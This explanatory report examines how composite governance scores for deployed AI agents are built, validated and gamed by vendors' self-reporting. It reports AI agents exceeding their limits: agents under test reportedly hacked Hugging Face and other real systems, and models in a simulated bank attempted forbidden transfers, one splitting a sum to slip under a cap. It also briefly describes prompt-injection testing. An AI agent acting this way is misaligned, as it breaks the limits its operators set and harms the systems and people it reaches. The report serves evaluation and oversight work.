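# How reliable are composite governance scores for deployed AI agents?

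## What a governance score for an AI agent is and how it is made

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with limited human direction, using tools such as a browser, email or a shell (a window for typed commands). A composite governance score is one number or grade that combines several indicators of how safely people build, control and oversee such an agent. Each indicator is a single item, such as "tested by a third party" or "runs in a sandbox" (a closed-off environment that limits what the software can reach). Security companies, industry bodies and researchers now publish these scores, most of which date from 2026.

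There is no sharp line between an agent and a chatbot, so *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 products, sets four requirements for an agent. The system must do most of a task on its own and turn to the user only for critical decisions. It must pursue a broad goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must have write access to a computer, so that it can change things outside the conversation, and it must handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks. The index counts an agent as deployed if the public can get it and use it without a software engineer to set it up. ChatGPT Agent, the Perplexity Comet browser and Microsoft Copilot Studio all qualify, but a tool that a company runs only for its own staff does not.

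### Who wants a single number

Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information per agent, so a purchasing department with ten candidates would have 450 entries to read and no agreed way to weigh them against each other. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes the result for AI models: approvals pile up, engineers wait, and risk decisions become guesswork. A single score can be used in a purchasing rule ("nothing below 60 without a review") or shown on a dashboard. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) proposes both uses, among others, for its own score.

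Between January 2025 and January 2026, professional liability insurers moved from policies that didn't mention AI to explicit terms or exclusions, according to the broker Willis (Insurance Business, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). To set a price, an insurer that explicitly covers agents needs some way to tell careful deployments from careless ones. In *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, Snape (2026) reports a warning from another broker, Lockton, that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards lose their effect. Rune Kvist, whose start-up AIUC offers both insurance and a standard for agents, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make certification depend on particular safety steps.

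The evidence about regulators is weaker. Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, writes that regulators, like buyers and security teams, are demanding more visibility into how these systems behave. A single score is only one way to provide that visibility, and Catteddu is an officer of an organisation that supplies such scores.

### From indicators to a grade

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an AI agent to read customers' emails, look up their orders and pay refunds. The rater that grades this agent may be a person, an organisation or an automated pipeline.

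The rater first chooses indicators, here four: whether the agent runs in a sandbox, whether a human approves large refunds, whether the agent logs every action, and whether an outside firm has tested it for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads. The choice of indicators limits what the score can measure. None of these four concerns privacy, so an agent that emailed one customer's address to another would lose no points.

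The rater then gathers evidence. The developer's security page describes a sandbox. The rater opens a demo account, tries a large refund and sees the approval request appear. A sales representative ticks "yes" for logging on a form. The rater finds nothing about outside testing. The sandbox and the log are therefore self-reported features, indicators whose only evidence is what the developer or vendor says. Gaps like the one for outside testing are common. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their catalogue. They marked these "none found" and kept "none" for confirmed absence. A rater who has to produce a number needs a rule for turning both into values.

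The rater then assigns each indicator a value, here from 0 to 3. Human approval gets a 2 because the shop can switch it off, though a stricter rater might have given it a 1. Finally, the rater applies an aggregation rule, the formula that turns the values into a score. Here, the rule divides each value by the maximum and multiplies the result by a weight.

| Indicator | Evidence | Value (0–3) | Weight | Points |
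|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in a sandbox | Developer's security page | 3 | 30% | 30 |
| Human approves large refunds | Rater's own trial | 2 | 30% | 20 |
| Logs every action | Vendor's answer on a form | 3 | 10% | 10 |
| Outside test for prompt injection | None found | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Total | | | 100% | 60 |

The agent scores 60 points, which is a C if an A starts at 80, a B at 65 and a C at 50. Forty of those points are based only on the vendor's claims. With equal weights, the same agent would score 67 and get a B. If the rater instead left out the unanswered item and spread its weight over the other three, the agent would score 86 and get an A.

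Published scores use more indicators and often add a rule for severe faults. *AgentAudit* (2026), for instance, takes a weighted sum of ten test scores for an agent, but caps the total at 30 if security or either of two other critical parts scores 29.9 or lower. Without such a cap, an agent that obeys any attacker could still get a high total through good marks for planning and memory.

### The scores now in use

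Today's scores differ mainly in the evidence they use. Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026), short for AI Risk Quadrant, relies on documents. An automated pipeline gathers vendor documentation, vulnerability registers and published security research, then scores each agent's default configuration on 21 indicators. People review the flagged results and approve the final list. The edition of 3 June 2026 covers 100 agents in ten classes and was still current at the end of November, although Adversa AI calls quarterly updates the minimum for accuracy. The pipeline uses published accounts of attacks that others have carried out, although SecurityWeek's headline, *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked*, suggests experiments. The formula also rewards an agent for being powerful as long as its defences match that power, so a high AIRQ score needs careful interpretation.

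RiskRubric, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, combines automated tests with public information. Its first version rates models, the trained systems that agents run on. At its launch in 2025, it covered more than 40 models. It tested each with over 1,000 prompts to see whether answers stayed consistent and over 200 adversarial prompts, and reviewed the developer's model card, the document that describes a model and its limits. The results are grouped into six categories: transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. A formula converts them into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. The tests affect the results in most categories, but transparency depends on what the developer has published about data, training and licences.

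A second version would extend RiskRubric to agents. According to Catteddu, it would drop reputation, previously weighted at 5%, because that heading mixed a vendor's track record with a model's behaviour. It would add "excessive agency", which covers whether a system stays within its permitted scope, at 16%. Security would fall from 25% to 20%, and the other four headings would get 16% each. Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases the new risk scores on impact, likelihood and attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the system do what the attacker wants. Several outside organisations would run the tests, and each score would have a confidence index. Catteddu describes that index as depending on how many test engines contributed, rather than how closely they agreed.

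The Alliance planned the launch for the third quarter of 2026, but Catteddu's article of 19 November still described it as upcoming. The scope is also not quite clear. Catteddu lists both agents and MCP servers (programs that offer tools and data to AI systems through a shared protocol). Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026), published the same day, lists only the servers as new coverage. SecurityBrief Asia's *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* (2026) reports that Tumeryk, one of the testing partners, already has a beta version of its own score for the new framework. For now, a buyer who sees a RiskRubric grade should assume that it describes a model.

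The ProofAgent Index mixes behaviour with governance evidence. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, computes it from four parts, each on a scale of 0 to 100: how the agent behaves in adversarial tests, the quality of its instructions and other context, its compliance with applicable rules, and governance, which covers matters such as ownership, monitoring and the ability to roll back a release. The four parts normally carry equal weight. The aggregation rule is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the parts together, each raised to the power of its weight, so that one very low value drags the whole score down:

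$$\text{score} = E^{w_E} \times Q^{w_Q} \times C^{w_C} \times G^{w_G}$$

Here *E*, *Q*, *C* and *G* stand for the four parts, and the weights *w* add up to 1. A small floor, set at 1 in Bousetouane's experiments, keeps a single zero from reducing the whole score to zero. Applied to the refund agent's four indicators with the weights from the table, this formula would give about 22 instead of 60. A serious fault such as a breach in tool use, or missing evidence on a mandatory rule, triggers a "hard block", which keeps the final score below the release threshold whatever the formula gives. The result falls into one of four bands: blocked, not ready, ready with caveats, or ready.

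Some projects score only an agent's behaviour, not its governance. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* runs 15 agents on two benchmarks and scores their consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. It does not report whether anyone monitors an agent after release.

These scores also rate different things. AIRQ, AgentAudit and the Princeton tracker rate agents. The ProofAgent Index rates one configuration of an agent, including its instructions and controls. The first version of RiskRubric rates models, as does the 0-to-1,000 score in Snyk's *New model risk scoring for AI models in Evo* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies.

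A grade for a model or a company does not carry over to an agent. Bousetouane tested the same models in 10,000 adversarial exchanges, with weak and with strong instructions, tool definitions and guardrails. The mid-sized model failed in 49.79% of exchanges under the weak set-up and 0.54% under the strong one. A rating of the model alone would have given both set-ups the same grade. The exchanges were designed to provoke failure, so these rates would be far too high as forecasts for ordinary use. Neelou and colleagues report a similar effect in AIRQ, where the same platform can receive scores that are points apart depending on whether they rate it as shipped or as configured by a customer.

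### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent scoring of the same agent gives the same result, while validity is how far the score measures what it is said to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kg too high is reliable but not valid as a measure of body weight, though it would still rank people in the right order. A constant error of this kind in agent scores would do little harm to a buyer choosing between two agents, but a lot to an insurer who has set a cut-off at 70.

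Raters pay some attention to reliability. Catteddu requires RiskRubric's test engines to give stable scores when rerun on the same target. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) adds a similar check to existing benchmarks, rerunning the agent to see whether its score stays in the same band. Adversa AI reports that its pipeline gives very close base scores from the same evidence. For a score built on documents, though, consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy, since a pipeline can award the same undeserved points every time it reads an inaccurate security page.

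A score's validity has to be checked against an outside measure, and Bousetouane attempted this with twelve configurations, covering every combination of two domains (healthcare and finance), three models and two levels of context quality. Each configuration received an index based on 25 test exchanges, then a pass or fail based on ten others with different traps. Four passed and eight failed, which makes 32 possible pairs of one pass and one fail. The passing configuration had the higher index in 31 of these pairs and tied in the other, which gives 98% if the tie counts as half.

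The figures in the same paper weaken the case for the composite. Bousetouane reports that the behaviour score alone would have ranked only 80% of pairs correctly. But in the results table, every failing configuration has a behaviour score of 52.04 or lower and every passing one has 96 or higher, so behaviour alone ranks all 32 pairs correctly. The hard blocks did not change any of the twelve scores. The other three parts of the composite caused a tie between a failing agent and a passing one. A healthcare agent with a weak model failed with 52.04 on behaviour, but it scored 92, 92 and 93 on context, compliance and governance, which gave it an index of 80.00. A finance agent that passed with 96 on behaviour had the same index.

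Twelve configurations are too few to settle whether governance evidence helps in general, and the same software supplied the traps for both the index and the outcome. Still, a buyer should worry about this failure, in which good paperwork raises the score of an agent that behaves badly.

### Older ratings as a comparison

Governance scores for agents are too new to have a long record, so much of the evidence on whether they work has to come from older kinds of scores. ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance performance, also combine many indicators and rely on companies' own disclosures. Because several agencies rate the same companies, researchers can measure how far the ratings agree. However, ESG ratings cover whole companies, and no single event shows that a rating was wrong. Credit ratings can be checked against decades of default records, and they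 also show what can happen when the rated party pays the rater. But a borrower's finances usually change slowly, whereas a developer can replace an agent's model overnight. Vendor security questionnaires, in which a supplier answers a customer's questions about its own controls, are the closest in content, since many of the questions would suit an agent almost word for word. They mostly cover the supplier's organisation and its conventional software, which does not follow instructions in the emails it processes, as an agent might.

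## Choosing the outcome the score should predict

The online shop's refund agent scored 60, but nobody can yet say whether that score is accurate. Checking it requires choosing a specific harmful outcome, counting how often it happens, and testing whether it happens less often with agents that score better. "Safety" is too vague to count because it covers different kinds of harm. A wrongful refund costs the shop money, a leaked address harms a customer, and an agent that rarely makes wrongful refunds can still be bad at protecting addresses.

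### Credit ratings and ESG ratings

Credit ratings have a fairly clear outcome to predict, because a borrower either pays on time or defaults. S&P Global publishes the default rates for each of its rating categories, so anyone can see whether lower-rated borrowers default more often. But S&P Global Ratings (2009) calls its ratings relative rankings, "not measures of absolute default probability", and also counts recovery (how much lenders get back after a default) as part of creditworthiness. Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* includes the estimated financial loss in its definition of credit risk. Both agencies have therefore had to decide how much weight to give severity as well as frequency, and a rater of AI agents has to make the same decision.

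People don't agree on what outcome ESG ratings should predict. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) attributes the large differences between ESG ratings partly to the fact that ESG performance depends on values, which vary between people and change over time. The ESG ratings in its sample have an average correlation of 0.54, against 0.99 for credit ratings. Credit ratings can also be checked against defaults, which eventually reveal a mistake even if all the agencies make it.

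People have long been confused about whether an ESG rating covers the risks that social and environmental problems pose to a company or the harm that the company does to others. Regulation (EU) 2024/3005, which has applied since 2 July 2026 according to Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources*, requires ESG raters to state a "clearly defined objective" and say whether they assess risks, impacts or both. Agent scores need a similar statement. If the refund agent leaks a customer's address and the customer never complains, the shop loses nothing, so a score that predicts the shop's losses would not count the leak.

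### Four outcomes a rater could choose

One advantage of attack success rate, which the planned second version of RiskRubric uses, is that testers can measure it before anyone deploys the agent, but the result depends heavily on the test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing. Testers have to decide what counts as success, what the attacker's goals are, what the attacker knows and can do, and how to count repeated attempts. An agent that gives way to 5% of single attempts will give way at least once in 20 independent attempts about 64% of the time. Two vendors with equally weak agents could therefore accurately report 5% and 64%.

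A precise definition of success can also be useless, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of counting any response that contains the word "hibiscus" as a success. Even a well-designed attack success rate doesn't measure how often people attack the agent in practice, how much damage a successful attack does, or what mistakes the agent makes without an attacker.

A count of harmful or unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks would include those mistakes. For the refund agent, it would include payments to people who weren't entitled to them and messages sent to the wrong customer, whatever the cause. This measure is close to what a buyer experiences, but it gives a wrong $5 voucher the same weight as a leaked customer database. It also depends on what counts as a task. If one vendor counts every email as a task and another counts every customer case, with five emails to a case, the first vendor's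 rate will be one-fifth of the second's for the same behaviour.

Severity-weighted loss deals with the voucher problem by adding up the cost of each harm. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, set out the basic calculation for an insurer:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{usage}$$

Suppose that, over 100,000 tasks, one agent pays 100 wrongful refunds of $20 each, and another causes a single data leak that costs $50,000. The first agent takes 100 times as many harmful actions, but the second causes 25 times the loss.

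Expected loss may be hard to estimate because rare, very expensive events could account for most of it. Trout and colleagues warn that losses from agents could take this form, in which case an insurer would learn very little from a few months without a large claim. Public incident databases also rarely, if ever, give exact costs. Until claims data build up, Trout and colleagues suggest estimating probability from tests under normal conditions, and the upper end of severity from deliberate attempts to break the system. Measuring loss in dollars will still leave out harms for which nobody files a claim, such as the leaked address.

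The fourth candidate is reported real-world incidents. A rater can look these up without running any tests, so this outcome takes the least work to measure of the four and is also the easiest to misuse. Reported incidents exclude every harm that nobody noticed or made public.

### Attempted and completed harm

Whichever outcome a rater chooses, they must also decide whether to count harmful actions that a control stopped. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (March 2026), Yu, Carroll and Bentley measured both the harmful actions that were stopped and those that were not. They asked two language models to move money in a simulated bank, whose rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums into several transfers. The requests were ordinary, and no attacker was involved.

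Each request ran under three conditions. In the first, the model could only talk. In the second, it had a transfer tool, and the software recorded forbidden transfers but let them through. In the third, the software blocked them. Llama 3.1, one of the models, never gave advice that broke the rules when it could only talk, so a score based on its conversation would have been perfect. With the tool, on requests that required some arithmetic first, it attempted violations in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%.

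Yu and colleagues conclude that counting only completed violations hides many attempts. This is sound in general, but the size of the gap between attempted violations (82%) and completed ones (41%) probably comes from the design of the experiment. Both percentages cover 100 runs with the tool, and the software blocked forbidden transfers in half of them. If the model attempted a violation in 41 of the 50 runs in each condition, and succeeded whenever the software didn't block it, the results would be exactly 82% and 41%. We therefore can't infer from the gap how well a real control would work.

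The experiment also assumed that the software caught every forbidden transfer. One agent responded to a request to move $2,000 with two transfers of $1,000, which a simple $1,000 limit would not catch. Yu and colleagues designed the requests as stress tests and used older open-weight models, so neither percentage is a forecast for a current product.

A simple formula connects the two kinds of harm:

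$$\text{completed harm rate} = \text{attempt rate} \times \text{share of attempts that controls miss}$$

Suppose one agent attempts 10 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks and its controls stop 99% of them, so it completes 0.1 per 1,000. A second agent attempts one per 1,000 and has no controls, so it completes one. As shipped, the first agent completes a tenth as many harmful actions as the second, but it would complete ten times as many if a customer switched its controls off.

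A governance score is supposed to cover how people control and oversee an agent, so its main number should predict completed harm in a stated configuration. Completed harm matters more to a buyer who will use the agent in that configuration and to an insurer who will pay for harm the controls don't prevent. Attempted harm matters more to a developer choosing a model, a buyer who plans to change the controls, and a regulator worried about what happens when a widely used safeguard fails. Attempts are also more frequent than completed harms, so they are easier to measure in a short trial. A rater should publish both figures where possible.

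To do so, the rater needs records of near misses, which are failures that a person or a control caught before they took effect. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends keeping such records so that analysts can measure failures separately from harms. It notes that aviation has mature confidential systems for reporting near misses, while practice in other fields varies widely. For the refund agent, "logs every action" should earn full marks only if the log includes the actions the controls blocked.

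### Why raw incident counts mislead

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Human editors review submissions to this public database, which are drawn largely from the press. Incident counts depend partly on how incidents are collected, so the 55% rise does not mean that AI became 55% more dangerous. An OECD monitor that automatically collects news reports in several languages counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Both sources cover all kinds of AI incidents, including deepfake scams, so neither total is a count of incidents involving agents.

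A single record can also represent many cases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching records for 2025 and estimated that these represented 10,014 to 110,025 cases.

Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw incident count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often a use leads to harm. A governance score should predict only the last of these.

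The number of incidents can rise while the rate per unit of use falls, if use grows faster. Trout and colleagues built indexes of incidents and use for 2023 to 2025. Incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80% over the period. This estimate is rough because it relies on three yearly data points and an incident index that mixes lawsuits with banned accounts. Trout also works for AIUC, the insurance start-up. The fall is much smaller in one of their comparisons that takes both figures from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%.

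Popular products also attract more scrutiny. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examines 1,901 AI incidents, warns that databases built from media reports overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files reports with the US securities regulator, apart from Alphabet. Because OpenAI has so many users and so much press coverage, we can't tell from this whether its products cause more harm per use. A rater who deducted points for every reported incident would penalise products for being popular.

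Driverless cars offer a rare chance to compare media reports with a fuller record. California requires companies that test them to report collisions within ten days and to state each year how many miles the cars drove. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's monthly counts from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two was only 0.123, and allowing for late news coverage raised it to no more than 0.199. Some of the mismatch may arise because the database includes a few incidents outside California, but a rater who relied on the database would have learned very little about which months had the most collisions.

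Other incidents go uncounted because nobody knows whose agent was responsible. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). It did not know who was behind it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, and OpenAI publicly named its models only on 21 July. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) notes that OpenAI recognised the agents as its own only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

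For those five days, anyone counting OpenAI's incidents would have missed a very serious one. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, the count might have stayed wrong for much longer. These agents were being tested, but a deployed agent could go unrecognised in the same way. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

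### Dividing incidents by use

Suppose agent A has 6 incidents in 2 million tasks and agent B has 2 in 100,000. A has three times as many incidents, but B's incident rate is nearly seven times as high (20 per million tasks, compared with 3 per million for A).

With so few incidents, chance could still explain the difference. If the two agents were equally safe and had eight incidents between them, B would have two or more about 5% of the time. One fewer incident would also halve B's rate.

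The count of use must also be limited to tasks in which the harm could occur. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. Suppose all eight incidents were wrongful payments, and all of B's tasks involved a payment but only 50,000 of A's did. A's rate would then be 120 per million payment tasks, six times B's. A vendor that reports only the total number of tasks can make a risky function look safe by including millions of harmless tasks.

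### What reporting laws would supply

According to Mengesha and colleagues, few laws required anyone to report AI incidents as of May 2026. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the authorities, but its definition of "serious" leaves out many harms. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act cover only a handful of developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. No other jurisdiction had a reporting duty specific to AI. A refund agent that pays the wrong customers would probably fall outside all of these laws.

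Where the laws apply, they could supply good evidence about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which asks companies for a root cause analysis and the chain of events behind a serious incident. That would help an authority work out which control failed. But most raters and buyers would never see the reports, because neither the EU rules nor the two state laws require their publication. Abraham and colleagues say that no other part of the AI incident record has California's combination of mandatory collision reports and miles driven, so a rater has to find usage figures elsewhere.

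The vendor or the buyer will usually have the number of tasks in its logs. Trout and colleagues want insurers to base premiums on measured use, as some motor insurers already do with driving data, so insurers may be able to insist on seeing that number. The measures they suggest, such as the number of calls to a model, would still need to be converted into tasks.

### Stating the claim under test

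Mengesha and colleagues recommend writing a precise question before counting anything. The question should name who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful events to count, and over what period. A claim about an agent's score also has to specify the agent's version and configuration.

| Part of the claim | Too vague to test | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Our support assistant | The online shop's refund agent |
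| Version | The latest | Release 4.2, with a named model version |
| Configuration | With guardrails | Human approval on for refunds above $100 |
| Use | Customer service | Refund requests that arrive by email |
| Harm | Unsafe behaviour | Completed refunds to people not entitled to them, per 1,000 requests |
| Period | In production | 1 January to 31 March 2027 |

The parts fit into one sentence, which also needs a number:

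> A score of *score* means that *version* of *agent*, in *configuration*, will cause no more than *number* instances of *harm* when people use it for *use* during *period*.

If the rater sets the number at 2 wrongful refunds per 1,000 requests and the shop's records show 5, the claim was wrong. A rater who offers only a ranking, as S&P does, can make the weaker claim that agents with higher scores will have lower rates of the same harm in the same use and period.

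## Checking whether self-reported answers are true

The rater has to check whether the refund agent has the features that earned its points before anyone can test whether its score predicts wrongful refunds. Forty of its 60 points depend on a security page and a ticked box. If the sandbox doesn't exist, the score should be 30, and changing the weights or the formula wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### How questionnaire answers drift from practice

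Customers had the same problem with suppliers long before AI agents. Before signing a contract, a customer sends the supplier a security questionnaire with questions such as "Do you encrypt customer data?" The supplier answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and sometimes adds a comment or an auditor's report. Some customers write their own questions, while others use a standard set, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire for cloud services. The customer's reviewer then reads the answers, follows up on the worrying ones and records a risk rating, often without looking at the supplier's systems.

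A self-reported answer can be wrong even when nobody is lying. The refund agent's sandbox might contain the code the agent runs but not the browser it uses, and the form has only one box for both. "We log all agent actions" might describe a plan for next quarter, or a policy engineers are supposed to follow. Suppliers also reuse old answers to save time, so a statement that was true of release 3 can reach a customer buying release 4.2. A supplier that admits to a missing control may also lose the sale, while a false claim to have it will probably go unchallenged unless something goes wrong.

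An outdated answer can understate or overstate a control, but the other three causes all bias answers towards "yes", so asking more questions won't make the errors cancel out.

An answer about an agent can also be true of the underlying model but not of the product. Staufer and colleagues found system cards (developers' accounts of how they tested a system) that covered the agent itself for only four of their 30 products. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the 30 operate at the highest levels of autonomy, and of those 13, only the same four have any published safety evaluation of the agent. A vendor that builds on another company's model can truthfully write "our model passed outside safety tests" even if nobody has tested what the model does with access to a payment system.

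### What happens when someone checks

US Department of Defense contractors turn their own answers into a number, which makes their scores an unusually close parallel to agent scores. NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information, has 110 requirements. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, so scores can run from −203 to 110. A rule in the Federal Register (2020) sets out three levels of assessment, each with a different degree of confidence in the score. Contractors do the Basic assessment themselves, and the government does the Medium and High ones.

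One of these self-reported scores was wrong by 246 points. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. An outside consultant told MORSECORP in July 2022 that its score was actually −142, but the company left the 104 in the government's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. MORSECORP admitted these facts in the settlement, announced in March 2025. A score of 104 allows at most six unmet requirements out of 110, but the outside audit found that 78% were unmet (Foley & Lardner, 2025), or about 86.

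The consultant reported the lower score to MORSECORP, which kept it out of the database for 11 months. A whistleblower brought the case to court and received $851,000 of the settlement. A rater who accepts outside tests as evidence should therefore ask the tester to send the results directly, or at least require the vendor to pass on every result.

Foley & Lardner also note that the settlement doesn't indicate any breach of protected information. The case is good evidence that a self-score can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show whether the missing controls led to harm. It also doesn't show how common such errors are, since we know about this one only because somebody sued.

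Even if the Department of Defense published all its assessments, they wouldn't show how common inaccurate self-reported scores are. The department had mostly relied on contractors' own statements and checked them only "in some instances", according to the Federal Register (2024). It chose which contractors to check partly by how critical the programme was, according to its *Supporting Statement* (2021). Contractors on critical programmes may score themselves more carefully because they expect to be assessed, so their average error could be much smaller than that of other contractors.

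Penalties for false scores have been rare. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts the MORSECORP settlement as the ninth of its kind under an initiative that the Department of Justice announced in 2021. The settlement was the first to punish a contractor for failing to update its self-score after an outside assessment produced a lower one, according to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025).

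A settlement doesn't always establish that an answer was false. In February 2025, the health insurer Centene and its subsidiary Health Net paid $11,253,400 to settle claims about a related security standard, but Alston & Bird point out that they denied the allegations. A rater tracking vendors' past answers should record MORSECORP's score as false and the Centene case as an unproven allegation.

Insurers can also cancel the policy. In July 2022, Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a cyber-insurance policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers alleged that the company's application had greatly overstated its use of multifactor authentication. The insurer said it learned after a ransomware attack that the company had used it only for its firewall. Within two months, the two sides agreed to cancel the policy, so no court decided whether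 the answer was false. If the allegation was right, the company had only partially deployed multifactor authentication, and nobody noticed until it made a claim.

Defence contractors have become less sure of their own scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports on a May 2026 survey of 302 contractors. Their average self-score rose from 33 to 51 in a year. Over the same period, the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%, having been 94% in 2024.

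A research firm ran the survey for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to these contractors and so benefits when they have doubts. Lower confidence may also reflect greater realism. When surveyed, contractors still expected the independent assessment phase to begin in November 2026, and preparing for it may have taught some of them how much the standard requires. The Trump administration suspended that phase in July. For now, the self-scores remain the only requirement, although about a third of the contractors surveyed were less than very confident in their own.

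### What public documents can confirm

Most raters of AI agents read what developers have published instead of sending questionnaires. This is still self-reporting, but raters can't ask follow-up questions. Staufer and colleagues built their index this way. They also opened accounts and tried demos where they could, but didn't test how the agents behaved.

The index has 1,350 entries, 45 for each of 30 agents, and at least one additional annotator reviewed each entry. The annotators found discrepancies in 37 entries (2.7%) and settled them by discussion. This low rate suggests that the index accurately records what the researchers could find, but it isn't evidence that the developers' statements are true.

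Asking developers for corrections didn't help much. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks, but only 23% replied, and four of the 30 made substantive comments. A rater who sends out draft scores shouldn't treat a missing reply as confirmation that the scores are right.

The documents contain the least information about safety. Safety fields make up less than a fifth of the index but account for 135 of its 227 empty entries. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Agents for business workflows had the highest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

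A completed field can still provide little information. HubSpot states that an outside firm did penetration testing (an authorized attempt to break in) on its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no account of the methods or results. "Tested by a third party" would be a truthful answer for Breeze, but a buyer still couldn't tell whether the testers tried prompt injection or whether it worked.

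One of the eight safety fields records known incidents, so a rater who turned the index into a score by counting filled fields would reward agents for having an incident on record. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the only product with information in all eight fields, and it is also one of eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. An agent with the same documentation and no incidents would fill only seven fields. The incidents field therefore needs separate treatment, whatever rule a rater adopts for empty fields.

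In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split eight commitments that AI companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then scored 16 companies on the public documents each had released by the end of 2024. Scores ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI and averaged 53%. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6% of them, so even deciding what a company has claimed isn't always easy.

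A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but published nothing about it. This ambiguity matters most for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because describing the protections in detail could help an attacker. Eleven companies scored zero on the weight-security commitment, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports support the lower figure.) These low scores are weak evidence that the companies protect their weights badly.

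Positive scores have problems too. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and outside analysis for fairness, so that "companies themselves control their scores" through what they publish. They also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other behaviour worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. These choices are reasonable for a study of public accountability, but for a buyer they mean that the score mainly measures disclosure and that a company can raise it by publishing more.

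### Limiting the points that a claim can earn

Adversa AI's AIRQ limits the points an agent can get for doubtful claims. It gives each agent 0 to 3 points on each of five kinds of defence: input filters, isolation, limits on actions, output filters and monitoring. The maximum for each kind depends on the best evidence available.

| Best evidence for the control | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Public evidence that others can check, such as open-source code or published tests | 3 |
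| Technical documentation from the vendor | 2 |
| Inference from how the agent is built | 1 |
| None | 0 |

Under similar caps, the refund agent's sandbox would earn at most 2, and only if the security page gave technical details. If a tick on a form counted for no more than 1, the agent's total would fall from 60 to 43, which is too low for a C.

Other Adversa AI rules also catch partial deployment. Adversa AI scores the default configuration, so a control that customers have to switch on earns no points. It also gives at most 1 point for limits on actions if a user can bypass the approval step with a single command or an "always allow" button. These rules are useful because they base the score on how a control works in practice as well as whether it exists.

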